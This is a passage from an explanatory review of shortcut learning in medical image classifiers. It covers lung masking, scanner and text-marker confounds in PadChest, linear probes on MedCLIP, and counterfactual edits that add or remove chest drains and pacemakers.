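Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to generators on more general grounds in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. A generator is itself an opaque network, so it is hard to tell whether a change reflects the classifier's decision or the generator's own tendencies. Their method uses no generator. For an image that the classifier labels negative, it finds the most similar positive image and the smallest set of that image's pixels that is enough for the positive label. It then moves the pixel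 values in a small patch of the negative image step by step toward the values in that set. If the label does not change, it tries a larger patch.

Kelly and colleagues applied this method to 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They report that it changed the classifiers' predictions while keeping the images closer to the originals than generative methods did. Researchers can also trace every change to a particular positive image. But editing brightness values in one patch will not show that the positive patients were lying down, so the method lacks the breadth that made the redrawn images useful in the audit.

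### Swapping the text by hand

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also edited images themselves, swapping the written text between paired positive and negative X-rays and leaving the rest of each image unchanged. Physics World reports that the models' performance depended on the text but doesn't give the size of the effect.

Swapping the text gives the audit's most direct evidence about the named artifact because it isolates one feature. It is also a tougher test than erasing the text, as Palepu and Beam showed with planted symbols.

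The swap shows that the detectors used the text, and the redrawn images suggest that text was only one of several differences they could use. Researchers could combine the two methods by pasting the original text back into a negative X-ray that the generative network has redrawn as positive. If the detector still classified the image as positive, the other changes would be enough without the text. If it classified the image as negative again, the text would have been necessary for the change to positive. Repeating this over many images would begin to show how much of the cue the text accounts for.

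### Redrawing one chosen property

A patient's position has no edges, so it can't be cut out of one X-ray and pasted into another as text can. Isolating a property like that takes a more controlled kind of generated image. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained a network on X-rays labelled with the view (front to back or back to front), the patient's age and sex, and whether there was fluid around the lungs. To change the view, they run the network backward, which turns the X-ray into a noise-like code that should hold everything about the image except the labelled properties. They then run the network forward from the same code with the other view specified.

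They used these images to test ten classifiers for fluid around the lungs. They had created a different degree of false association between view and fluid in each classifier's training data. Changing the view changed the prediction in 11% of cases for the classifier trained with no such association and in 47% for the one trained with the strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten and did not clearly indicate this reliance on view.

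The 11% is a useful baseline because it includes verdicts that changed for reasons other than the planted shortcut, such as unintended changes to the images during editing. In a separate evaluation of the method, a checking classifier found the intended view in 99.6% of the edited images, but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. Some of those mismatches may be the checker's mistakes, and some may be fluid that the network added or removed. Side effects of the editing should have been similar for all ten classifiers, so the rise from 11% to 47% is stronger evidence than either number alone.

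Xing and colleagues also used the edited images to reduce the classifier's reliance on the view. They added copies with the view reversed to the training data, which made the view a weaker predictor of fluid. Under the strongest association between view and fluid, changing the view then altered 11.5% of classifications, compared with 59.3% for a classifier trained without the copies. Duplicating images with under-represented combinations of view and fluid was less effective, and so were standard adjustments such as cropping and rotation. The method requires a dataset that records the view and a researcher who already suspects it, whereas the network in the COVID-19 audit needed only the two sets of X-rays.

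## PadChest: predictions without lungs, and a letter tied to a scanner

Networks can also predict diseases with the lungs hidden when all the images come from one hospital. PadChest contains more than 160,000 chest X-rays from the San Juan Hospital in Alicante, Spain, taken between 2009 and 2017 on machines from two makers, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. Differences between hospitals, which were present throughout the COVID-19 datasets, therefore can't be the cue. For most of the diseases in PadChest, nobody has named a single artifact. For collapsed lungs there are two candidates, the general look of the Imaging Dynamics images and a letter "R" printed on them, but researchers have not yet separated their effects.

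### Five versions of each X-ray

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained networks to recognise five conditions: pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (effusion), air around the lungs (pneumothorax), and deflated areas of lung (atelectasis). They made five versions of each of 93,203 X-rays, using lung outlines drawn by another network.

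| Version | What stays visible |
|---|---|
| Full | The whole image |
| No lungs | Everything outside the lung outlines, including the heart |
| No lungs, box | Everything outside a rectangle around the lungs |
| Only lungs | The area inside the outlines |
| Only lungs, box | The area inside the rectangle |

They trained separate networks on each version and tested every network on all five. Unlike the black-square experiment on COVID-19 data, this design includes networks trained on full images and then tested on images without lungs, which gives better evidence of what they normally use.

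When the training and test images were masked the same way, all the networks did well. For effusion, the AUCs were between 0.85 and 0.93. For pneumonia, networks trained with the whole lung rectangle removed still reached at least 0.74.

Some of this performance requires no sign of disease. Sourget and colleagues also trained simple models without images, using only the patient's birth year and sex and the X-ray's projection (front to back or back to front). These had AUCs of 0.77 for cardiomegaly, 0.72 for effusion, 0.71 for atelectasis, 0.70 for pneumothorax and 0.60 for pneumonia. A network can probably estimate all three inputs from the shoulders, neck and outline of the body. The networks given images without lungs had higher AUCs, so they must have used something else as well, or estimated the patient's age and condition more precisely than a birth year allows.

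### Better without lungs than with lungs only

For all five conditions, the networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs. On the lung-only images, which hid everything outside the lung outlines, their AUCs for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia were near or below 0.5. Showing the whole rectangle instead raised the AUCs considerably.

The researchers then masked the lungs along with a margin around them, which they widened step by step. For most conditions, the largest drop in performance came only once the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the AUC stayed above chance until the whole image was masked. When the researchers instead kept only the lungs and a margin around them, the networks needed a wide margin to do about as well as on full images.

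These networks clearly used information from outside the lungs, but it is less clear that they made poor use of the lungs. Their training images had no black patches, and leaving only the lungs blacks out more of the picture than removing them does. Sourget and colleagues compared the networks' internal features for full and masked images, on a scale where 1 means the features point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for images with only lungs, which suggests that the networks processed the lungs-only images less like the full images used in training. That could explain part of the networks' failure on lungs alone, but not their success on images without lungs.

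Training on masked images avoids this problem. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, trained networks on NIH X-rays with a tight or a loose mask around the lungs. Tight masks lowered performance on abnormalities, and loose masks restored some of it. Tissue beside the lungs may be medically relevant to the diagnosis, but a loose mask also lets in more of anything else that predicts the label. Their test was somewhat too easy because they split the data by image, not by patient, so X-rays of one person could appear in both training and testing.

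### What a lung mask leaves visible

A radiologist could object that removing the lungs does not remove the disease. An enlarged heart is still visible between the blacked-out lungs. Fluid in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall, may fall outside the lung outline and stay visible too. The shape of the blacked-out area can also indicate disease, because fluid at the base of a lung changes the outline the software draws.

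This objection is much weaker when a rectangle covers the lungs, because it also hides most of the heart and the shape of the lungs, although its size and position still depend on them. The effusion networks still had AUCs of at least 0.85. Pneumonia is the hardest result to explain by visible disease because it is an infection of the lung itself, so its AUC of 0.74 is better evidence of a shortcut than the higher AUCs for effusion.

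A larger mask would strengthen the case. Chapagai and colleagues, in their study of saliency maps, drew one region around both the lungs and the heart, extended it into the recesses at the base of the lungs, where fluid gathers, and then widened it. Blacking out that region in PadChest would leave very little of the chest in which a disease could be visible.

Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images, three for each combination of condition and masking. The resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions in the images without lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart in an image where the heart was still visible. This supports the view that the networks used something other than ordinary signs of disease, but a single reader can't establish it. The resident did not know the projection, which affects how large the heart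 looks, and found even some of the full images hard to read.

In the external test on 22,004 NIH images, the networks trained without lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, against 0.56 to 0.72 for those trained on full images. The lower scores could be explained by reliance on cues specific to the Spanish hospital, or by the change in image type, since these networks had trained on X-rays with the lungs removed and the NIH images were all complete. Networks trained only on lungs did no better, at 0.53 to 0.60, and they too were tested on a kind of image that was absent from their training.

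### Pacemakers, edges and discs

To look for the cues, the researchers used SHAP, which covers different combinations of small regions and estimates how much each region contributes to the score. On one X-ray, a pacemaker raised the score for an enlarged heart, but the network also responded to the heart itself, so the pacemaker was only part of the cue. On an image without lungs, the SHAP map highlighted areas near the edge where nothing remarkable was visible. Sourget and colleagues add that such methods explain one image at a time and may miss a cue that is present everywhere, such as scanner noise.

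They repeated the masking experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, this time training networks to detect glaucoma. Doctors look for glaucoma in the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. As one would hope, networks trained and tested without the disc did poorly, with an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when a rectangle around the disc was missing. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for full photographs. Masking therefore does not always leave a usable cue behind, which makes the chest results more convincing.

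But a network restricted to the disc may still use the wrong feature. The sign of glaucoma is the size of the "cup" inside the disc relative to the disc, not the size of the disc alone. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs but not the healthy ones, the disc-only network's AUC rose to 1.0. The larger opening also exposed a ring of tissue around the disc, so the network may have responded to the ring or the size of the opening. Either way, differences in disc size could account for part of the 0.78.

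### A scanner with few collapsed lungs

PadChest records the maker of each machine, which is strongly associated with pneumothorax. In the training data for *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Philips machines supplied 270 of the positive images and Imaging Dynamics machines only 36, although each maker supplied about half of all the images. A rule based only on the maker would have an AUC of about 0.73 on that study's test set. That is slightly better than the 0.70 that Sourget and colleagues got from a baseline that used birth year, sex and projection but not the scanner.

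Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied the same problem in MedCLIP, a network trained on other X-ray collections to match images to medical text. They left its image-reading part unchanged and trained only small classifiers on top of it, one set for pneumothorax and another for cardiomegaly. The table compares their final classifiers with the diversity study's network, which was trained from scratch.

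| Network and condition | Positive test images, Philips / Imaging Dynamics | AUC, all images | AUC, Philips only | AUC, Imaging Dynamics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, pneumothorax | 74 / 3 | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.525 |
| MedCLIP, pneumothorax | 78 / 4 | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.852 |
| MedCLIP, cardiomegaly | 957 / 909 | 0.905 | 0.893 | 0.917 |

Cardiomegaly is about equally common on both makers' machines, so knowing the scanner doesn't help, and the overall AUC lies between the AUCs for the two makers. For pneumothorax, the overall AUC is higher than both because it includes comparisons between patients imaged on different makers' machines. Nearly half of all pairs consist of a positive Philips image and a negative Imaging Dynamics one. To reach the overall AUCs in the table, the network trained from scratch must have ranked at least 95% of those pairs correctly, and MedCLIP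 at least 94%. When both images came from Philips machines, they ranked only 64% and 80% of pairs correctly.

We would expect this gap if both networks used the scanner as a cue. It could also arise if the hospital sent its sicker patients to the Philips machines, because the healthy-looking patients on the other machines would then be easier to tell apart from people with collapsed lungs. As with the hip fractures at Mount Sinai, the machine may be correlated with the patient group.

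In the diversity study, the researchers also tracked the score of every test image during training. When the training data included images from both makers, the three positive images from Imaging Dynamics stood out as the hardest for the network to classify. When the researchers trained on Philips images alone, those three no longer stood out, and the AUC on Imaging Dynamics images rose from 0.525 to 0.666. Adding a machine's images to the training data normally improves a network's performance on them. Here it did the opposite, most likely because the network had learned to treat the look of an Imaging Dynamics image as a sign of health. With only three positive patients, though, chance could account for much of the difference.

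These results don't show which image features the networks used to identify the scanner. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Imaging Dynamics images also have an "R", a laterality marker, in the corner. Networks could have used the letter, the scanner's noise and texture, or both.

### Early layers and late layers

To look for an answer, they used linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier attached to one layer of a finished network. It averages each of the layer's features over the whole image and turns the averages into a score in the same way as a network's own prediction layer:

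*p* = σ(*b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ *x̄*ₖ)

Here *x̄*ₖ is the average of feature *k*, *w*ₖ is its weight, *b* is a constant, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Training changes only *w*ₖ and *b*, not the network, so the probe measures what is easy to read at that depth.

The idea that depth can reveal the kind of shortcut comes from Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They took 2,914 chest X-rays, half of them with pneumothorax, and planted a cue that matched the diagnosis perfectly. In one experiment the cue was faint random noise over the whole image, and in others it was a small square, either in a fixed place or in a random one. They then compared each network with one trained on clean images, using probes at several depths. Their measure was confidence, the distance of a score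 from 0.5:

confidence = |*p* − 0.5|

Probe confidence ranges from 0 (undecided) to 0.5. It was far too high in the earliest layers when the cue was noise, but the excess appeared only in later layers when the cue was a square. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise consists of simple features that need little processing by the network, while a square needs more processing to recognise.

The averaging inside the probe probably contributes to this. A letter of 10 by 10 pixels covers about 0.2% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so in an early layer it barely changes any average, while noise changes the values being averaged across the whole image. The last layers have a coarser grid, often 7 by 7 cells, so a single cell that responds strongly to a letter accounts for about 2% of the cells averaged.

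Whether a cue is local or spread out also affects how well a remedy works. Boland and colleagues trained a second network on a small set of clean images and used it to guide the first. They measured the gap in detection rate between patients whose images followed the planted pattern and those whose images went against it. With a cue that was 95% linked to the diagnosis, the remedy reduced this gap from 0.91 to 0.09 for the fixed square, but only from 0.94 to 0.37 for the noise. A team that blamed the letter when the real cue was the scanner's noise could overestimate how well this remedy would work.

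### What the probes found in MedCLIP

Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the end. For pneumothorax in PadChest, confidence jumped at the third block and then stayed fairly steady, both for patients with the disease and for those without it, on both makers' machines. It was highest for healthy patients imaged on Imaging Dynamics machines, peaking at 0.42. For cardiomegaly, confidence stayed low and was similar for the two makers. In the same study, chest drains, which are local objects, were associated with a rise in confidence in the later blocks.

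An early jump fits a cue that is spread over the image, such as scanner noise. But the researchers write that the curves are not enough to decide whether the cue was the scanner or the letter. The test set had only four positive pneumothorax images from Imaging Dynamics machines, and the training set had 29, so the curve for those patients is very uncertain.

Even with more patients, confidence would not show whether a score is right. It measures only how far the score is from 0.5, so scores of 0.08 and 0.92 both have a confidence of 0.42. Boland and colleagues used equal numbers of healthy and sick patients, whereas only 0.4% of the PadChest patients had pneumothorax. A probe that learned only that the disease is rare could give everybody a score near 0.004, which counts as a confidence of almost 0.5. The low curves for cardiomegaly, which is also uncommon, suggest that rarity isn't the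 full explanation, but it makes a high curve for pneumothorax weaker evidence.

Boland and colleagues also trained the entire network on images with the planted cue, whereas Pedersen and colleagues trained only probes on MedCLIP's fixed layers. MedCLIP had never trained on PadChest, so any link between scanner and pneumothorax could enter only through the probes. A letter may become detectable at a different depth in MedCLIP than in a network that had learned to use it. The early jump is weak evidence for scanner noise, and because a network can use both cues, it is not evidence against the letter.

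### Locating cues that people cannot see

Another approach locates the cue in the image without requiring anyone to recognise it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called OSCAR, which compares three networks. The first is the disease classifier suspected of using a shortcut. The second is trained to detect the same disease, but on data in which the suspected variable, such as sex, is balanced between sick and healthy patients. The third is trained to predict that variable.

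For each network, the researchers make saliency maps of the test images, divide every map into the same regions and rank the regions by importance. They then take each region's median rank over all the images. This gives three lists, *T* for the suspect classifier, *B* for the balanced one and *A* for the one that predicts the variable. Some regions will rank highly in all three lists simply because the chest is there, so the method removes whatever *B* can predict:

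*e*(*T*) = *T* − (best straight-line prediction of *T* from *B*)

*e*(*A*) = *A* − (best straight-line prediction of *A* from *B*)

OSCAR's main result is the correlation between these two remainders. If it is high, the suspect classifier differs from the balanced one by favouring the same regions as the network that predicts the variable. Mapping each region's contribution to the correlation then shows where the shortcut may be.

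Achara and colleagues tried this on effusion in CheXpert images. In the suspect classifier's training data, almost all the patients with fluid were women and almost all those without it were men. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image, and it fell toward zero as they added more patients who broke the pattern. A probe could predict the patient's sex about equally well from the suspect classifier (AUC 0.92) and the balanced one (0.91), so a probe alone would not have shown that the suspect classifier relied on sex much more.

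The maps for X-rays had no clear centre, which suggests a cue spread over the chest. The researchers are cautious about this conclusion because fluid does not always appear in the same place and two network designs gave different maps. When they weakened the regions the maps had highlighted, accuracy in the worst-served group of patients rose from 26% to 30% for one design and fell slightly for the other. A correlation between rankings also can't prove that a region caused the prediction.

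Achara and colleagues did not test OSCAR on PadChest. If it were applied there with the scanner as the suspected variable, a strong contribution from one corner would suggest the letter was the cue, and an even spread would suggest noise or texture. The main obstacle would be training the balanced network, since only a few dozen pneumothorax images come from Imaging Dynamics machines. Researchers could avoid this by using cardiomegaly, for which each maker supplied thousands of positive images, and selecting a training set in which the diagnosis is correlated with the scanner. That would show which cue a network tends to learn from these images, but not which one the pneumothorax networks had used.

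### Separating the letter from the scanner

A direct test needs images in which the letter doesn't match the scanner's look. An image generator can change the look. In *Counterfactual contrastive learning*, Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) trained a network to redraw PadChest images as if they came from the other maker's machine. The redrawn images fooled a scanner classifier 95% of the time. But the generator also removed printed text when it turned an Imaging Dynamics image into a Philips one, and added text when it did the reverse, so a plain scanner swap changes both the letter and the look.

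Researchers could distinguish the explanations by adding a second edit. Starting from an Imaging Dynamics image with an "R", they could erase only the letter, swap only the scanner's look and paste the original letter back, or change both. Few of these images show pneumothorax, so a network that uses either cue should give a lower pneumothorax score when that cue is present. The table shows the pattern expected under each explanation.

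| Version of the image | Network uses only the letter | Network uses only the scanner's look | Either cue is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging Dynamics look, "R" | Low | Low | Low |
| Imaging Dynamics look, no letter | Higher | Low | Low |
| Philips look, "R" | Low | Higher | Low |
| Philips look, no letter | Higher | Higher | Higher |

If the effects of the two cues add up, the middle rows would fall between the others. The test measures how the score changes, not whether the diagnosis is right, so it does not depend on the four positive patients. It can use negative images, and the MedCLIP test set alone has 10,966 of those from Imaging Dynamics machines. Researchers would also have to edit patches of the same size elsewhere as a control.

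Some evidence suggests that the scanner swaps are realistic enough. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on one maker's images, then tested them on real images from the other maker and generated images in its style. The changes in performance on the two kinds of image had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of several simple edits, such as sharpening. The correlation is probably high partly because performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, since the rank correlation was only moderate (0.49). The result also applies only to the swap as a whole. A generator could fool a scanner classifier by getting the contrast and text right while missing the fine noise, and the edited images would then understate the noise's effect.

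Roschewitz and colleagues note that only some of the Imaging Dynamics images have printed text, which allows a simpler check that needs no generator. Researchers could take that manufacturer's images of healthy patients and compare the pneumothorax scores of those with and without the letter. If the scores were about the same, the letter would probably matter little when the image already has the scanner's look. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the hospital may have printed the letter only in certain years, on certain devices or for certain kinds of patients.

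## Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The PadChest networks may have detected collapsed lungs partly by recognising the scanner. In other collections, researchers more often suspect the chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. Networks do better on patients who have a drain, and several papers treat this as evidence that they use it as a cue. Researchers have since tested this more directly by editing drains into and out of X-rays. They found that networks can use the drain, but that removing it from the image may leave much of the cue in place.

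### How a treatment ends up in the positive images

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by pushing a drain through the chest wall to let out the air around the lung. They then take more X-rays to check the tube's position and whether the lung has expanded again. If some air remains, the radiologist's report still mentions a pneumothorax, and software that processes the report labels the image positive. One patient may have a single X-ray before treatment and several after, so most of the positive images can show a drain even though every patient started without one.

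A drain also has sharp edges and looks much the same in every patient, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be a barely visible line. But patients without a drain need a detector most, because a collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated and is usually harmless once treated.

### Better results on patients with drains

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without drains, and then recorded which of the positive test images showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall.

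By their count, 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which does not quite fit the AUCs. If cases with and without drains are ranked against the same negatives, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. In the labels that Pedersen and colleagues used for the NIH test set, the share with a drain is 63%, which would give 0.88.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks trained on CheXpert. Two data science students labelled the drains in the CheXpert test images. The training sets ranged from 4,000 to 24,000 images, and the gap appeared at every size. *Beyond Distribution Shift* also reproduced the 2019 result closely, using drain labels from a detector trained on a different collection. The table shows the results for the largest training set and for the MedCLIP probes.

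| Network and test images | Negatives used | AUC, positives with drains | AUC, positives without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | Not divided by drain | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Trained on CheXpert, CheXpert | None with drains | 0.847 | 0.767 |
| Trained on CheXpert, NIH | None with drains | 0.811 | 0.655 |
| MedCLIP with probe, NIH | Divided by drain | 0.840 | 0.812 |

The small MedCLIP gap, 0.028, doesn't show that MedCLIP relied less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues split both the positives and the negatives by drain, so every patient in one group had a drain and no patient in the other did. A network can't use drains to rank patients within either group. The CheXpert experiments compared positives with drains against negatives without them, which gave a network that relied on drains the full advantage of doing so.

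### What a gap between groups leaves open

If doctors drain only the largest collapsed lungs, a network that ignores drains will still do better on patients who have them, because their disease is easier to see. These patients may also be sicker, lie on their backs for the X-ray and have other tubes and wires. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) make the same point about pacemakers in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*. If pacemakers tend to appear together with printed text, a difference in AUC cannot show which of the two a network uses.

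Researchers at a Munich hospital ruled out some of these explanations. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested CheXNet, a network trained on the NIH images, on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. They had labels for tubes in patients with and without pneumothorax, and for the width of the gap between lung and chest wall (under 1 cm, 1 to 2 cm, or over 2 cm). The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the three gap widths.

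| Patients with pneumothorax | Patients without pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Without tubes | With tubes | 0.483–0.593 |
| All | All | 0.722–0.818 |
| With tubes | Without tubes | 0.801–0.875 |

CheXNet did little or no better than chance at distinguishing patients who had a pneumothorax but no tube from patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax, even for the largest collapsed lungs (AUC 0.550). Neither size nor position can explain this, because the result holds for each size and every patient was lying down. Tubes were present in 73% of the patients with pneumothorax and 13% of the others, so a rule based only on the presence of a tube would have an AUC of 0.80, about the same as CheXNet's on the whole set.

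This is much better evidence than the original gap, but patients with tubes could still differ in other ways. Some patients with tubes but no pneumothorax may have had lungs that had only just re-expanded, or a little remaining air the radiologist could not see.

CheXNet also did poorly on the emergency unit's upright X-rays, which showed no tubes or other foreign material. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for the combined verdict of three radiology residents and 0.837 for that of three residents from other specialties.

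Training a network to find the collapsed lung itself seems to reduce the problem. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, trained one network on data in which 47% of the positive images had an outline of the pneumothorax, and another on data in which all of them did. On the Munich images, the first network had an AUC of 0.601 for patients without tubes and 0.767 for those with them. The second scored 0.831 and 0.892, a much smaller difference. It had also trained on images from more hospitals, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers hope that outlines will also protect against unnoticed confounders, since they direct training toward the disease without requiring a list of artifacts.

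### Editing only the artifact

Weng and colleagues tested the drain itself by generating a copy of each X-ray with the drain removed or added. These copies should differ from the originals only in the drain, whereas the generated images in the COVID-19 audit could change in any way that made them look like the other class.

The method, FastDiME, needs two networks to make the edit. One is a guide, a classifier trained to recognise drains. The other is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing random noise a little at a time. To remove a drain, FastDiME first adds noise to the X-ray:

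*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ × *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) × *ε*

Here *x*₀ is the original, *ε* is random noise, and *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 toward 0 as the step number *t* rises. For medical images, the researchers stopped at step 160 of 400, which leaves part of the original image in place. The diffusion model then works backward to step 0. At each step it estimates the noise, written *ε̂*, and rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

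*x̂* = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*ₜ) × *ε̂*) / √*a*ₜ

FastDiME passes this estimate to the guide and calculates which small changes would reduce the following quantity:

guide's error for the answer "no drain" + 50 × distance from the original image

FastDiME shifts the image in that direction while removing some of the noise. The distance term discourages unnecessary changes. An earlier method, DiME, ran a full extra denoising process at every step to get a clean image for the guide. On 1,000 photographs of faces, DiME took about 12 hours and FastDiME took 46 minutes.

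In the second half of the process, FastDiME also makes a mask. It compares the estimated clean image with the original, marks the places where they differ by more than a threshold, and widens those areas slightly. Everywhere else it restores the original:

new image = mask × edited image + (1 − mask) × original

During the edit, the restored parts carry the same level of noise as the rest of the image. The method recalculates the mask as the edit proceeds, and nobody has to draw it. But the mask only shows where the edit is already changing the image most, so if the guide pushes the diffusion model to alter the edge of the lung, the mask will allow that change too.

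### What happened to the scores

To check that the method could measure reliance on the artifact, Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers using three datasets for each disease, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images contained the artifact. At 50%, the artifact was equally common in positive and negative images, so it did not predict the diagnosis. They tested each classifier on new images with the same mix as its training data, then on a balanced set with equal numbers of all four combinations of disease and artifact. They then added the artifact to each balanced test image that lacked it, removed it from the others, and recorded the change in the classifier's score.

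| Diagnosis and artifact | Positives with artifact in training | AUC, same mix | AUC, balanced | Average fall after removal | Average rise after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
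| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

For all three artifacts, the edits had more effect on classifiers trained with a tighter link. As in the experiments on X-ray view, flaws in the edits can't easily explain this pattern, because the classifiers received the same edits. The pattern is good evidence that the classifiers had learned to use the artifacts, or something else that the edits changed along with them.

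Linking pacemakers to the diagnosis lowered the AUC on balanced images from 0.73 to 0.58. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier found no measurable harm, but they had few pacemaker patients.

The average changes in the table understate how much individual scores moved, because rises and falls offset each other. Reversing the pacemaker moved a typical score by 0.12 in the classifier trained without a link to pacemakers, where the rises and falls nearly cancelled out, and by 0.36 in the fully linked classifier. Up to a third of the movement in the fully linked classifier may therefore be unrelated to the shortcut. For drains, a typical score moved by 0.03 without the link and 0.13 with the full link.

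In their experiments on X-ray view, Xing and colleagues used a separate control to test whether the planted shortcut had simply made the classifiers more sensitive to any disturbance. They compared each generated image with an ordinary random alteration of the original. The ordinary alterations changed about the same number of predictions however strong the shortcut was, which rules out that explanation but not side effects specific to the image generator.

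### Why removing the drain did so little

For the classifier trained with a drain in every positive image, adding a drain raised the score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Yet this classifier depended heavily on whatever distinguished patients with drains. The balanced set included conflicting pairs, in which the patient with pneumothorax had no drain and the patient without pneumothorax had one. Suppose the classifier ranked pairs with the same drain status correctly 70% of the time, about as well as the classifier trained on balanced data. Its overall AUC of 0.65 would then mean that it ranked the conflicting pairs correctly only about 22% of the time.

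The fall may be small because the edits left parts of the drain behind. Another possible reason is that drains appear with other tubes, wires and signs of serious illness, which remain in the image after the drain is removed. Adding a drain to an image without those features would then have a larger effect than removing one from an image that has them. Also, if the original score was close to 1, even a large fall in the log-odds could reduce it only slightly. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, so the 0.04 should not be read as the drain's share of the cue.

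Removing pacemakers had a larger effect than adding them, the opposite of the pattern for chest drains. A pacemaker is a compact metal box, so it may be easier to erase completely than a long tube crossing the ribs. It may also be harder to draw convincingly.

### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted X-rays of patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. These are rare, and the test set of CANDID-PTX, the collection they used, had only 16. They therefore took images with both and removed the pneumothorax, using a diffusion model that follows a written description of the desired image, in this case one with no acute disease. One mask marks the pneumothorax as the area to change, and another marks the drain as the area to keep. After every step, the program restores the drain from the original. The model can still adjust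 the rest of the image so that the edit has no visible border.

After discarding poor edits, the researchers had 628 images. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was 93.3% accurate on real test images but 17.9% accurate on the edited ones, where it still reported a pneumothorax in about 82% of images from which the pneumothorax had been removed. A second network, trained on other data to outline both the pneumothorax and the drain, was 93.7% accurate on the real images and 81.7% accurate on the edited ones. Because this network detected no pneumothorax in most of the edited images, poor editing probably does not explain the first network's failure.

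The classifier still labeled images positive after the researchers edited out the collapsed lung, so it did not need the disease to do so. One of the study's figure captions says that the classifier detects chest drains instead. This slightly overstates the finding, because the edited images keep not only the drain but also the patient's position, other tubes and everything else that accompanies treatment. To show that the drain was needed, the researchers would have to remove it too and see whether the remaining positives disappeared.

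Their comparison of editing methods shows why the second mask is necessary. Without a mask, another method, LANCE, could remove the drain along with the pneumothorax it was meant to remove, because the diffusion model had learned that the two go together. DiffEdit, which finds its own mask, often marked the drain as well as the pneumothorax, or instead of it. Its masks scored 18.4 on a scale where 100 means perfect overlap with human outlines of the pneumothorax. FastDiME's masks work differently, but they also depend on what a network has learned to associate with the requested change.

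### When a device detector responds to disease

FastDiME is guided by a detector that must register when the drain has gone. Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) give an example in *PRISM* of how such a detector can be wrong. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to CheXpert X-rays, using captions made from the dataset's labels. If the caption is changed from a patient with many medical devices to one with none, the generator redraws the X-ray to match, without a mask.

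Kumar and colleagues checked the results with a classifier that reports support devices, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) and "no finding". It was 86% accurate for devices on ordinary test images, but it still reported devices in images from which the generator had removed them. They think this happened because devices and pleural effusion often occur together in CheXpert, so the classifier had learned to treat the fluid as a sign of a device. That would be the reverse of the usual shortcut, in which a classifier treats a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung.

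The evidence for this explanation is limited. The paper gives examples of the failure but not its frequency. Elsewhere it reports that removing devices changed the device prediction of an EfficientNet, the same type of network, by 0.845 on average, so most edits probably did change the classification. The edits might also have left some device behind. In one example with several tubes, the generator redrew the anatomy badly, and in another, removing the devices made the patient look more female.

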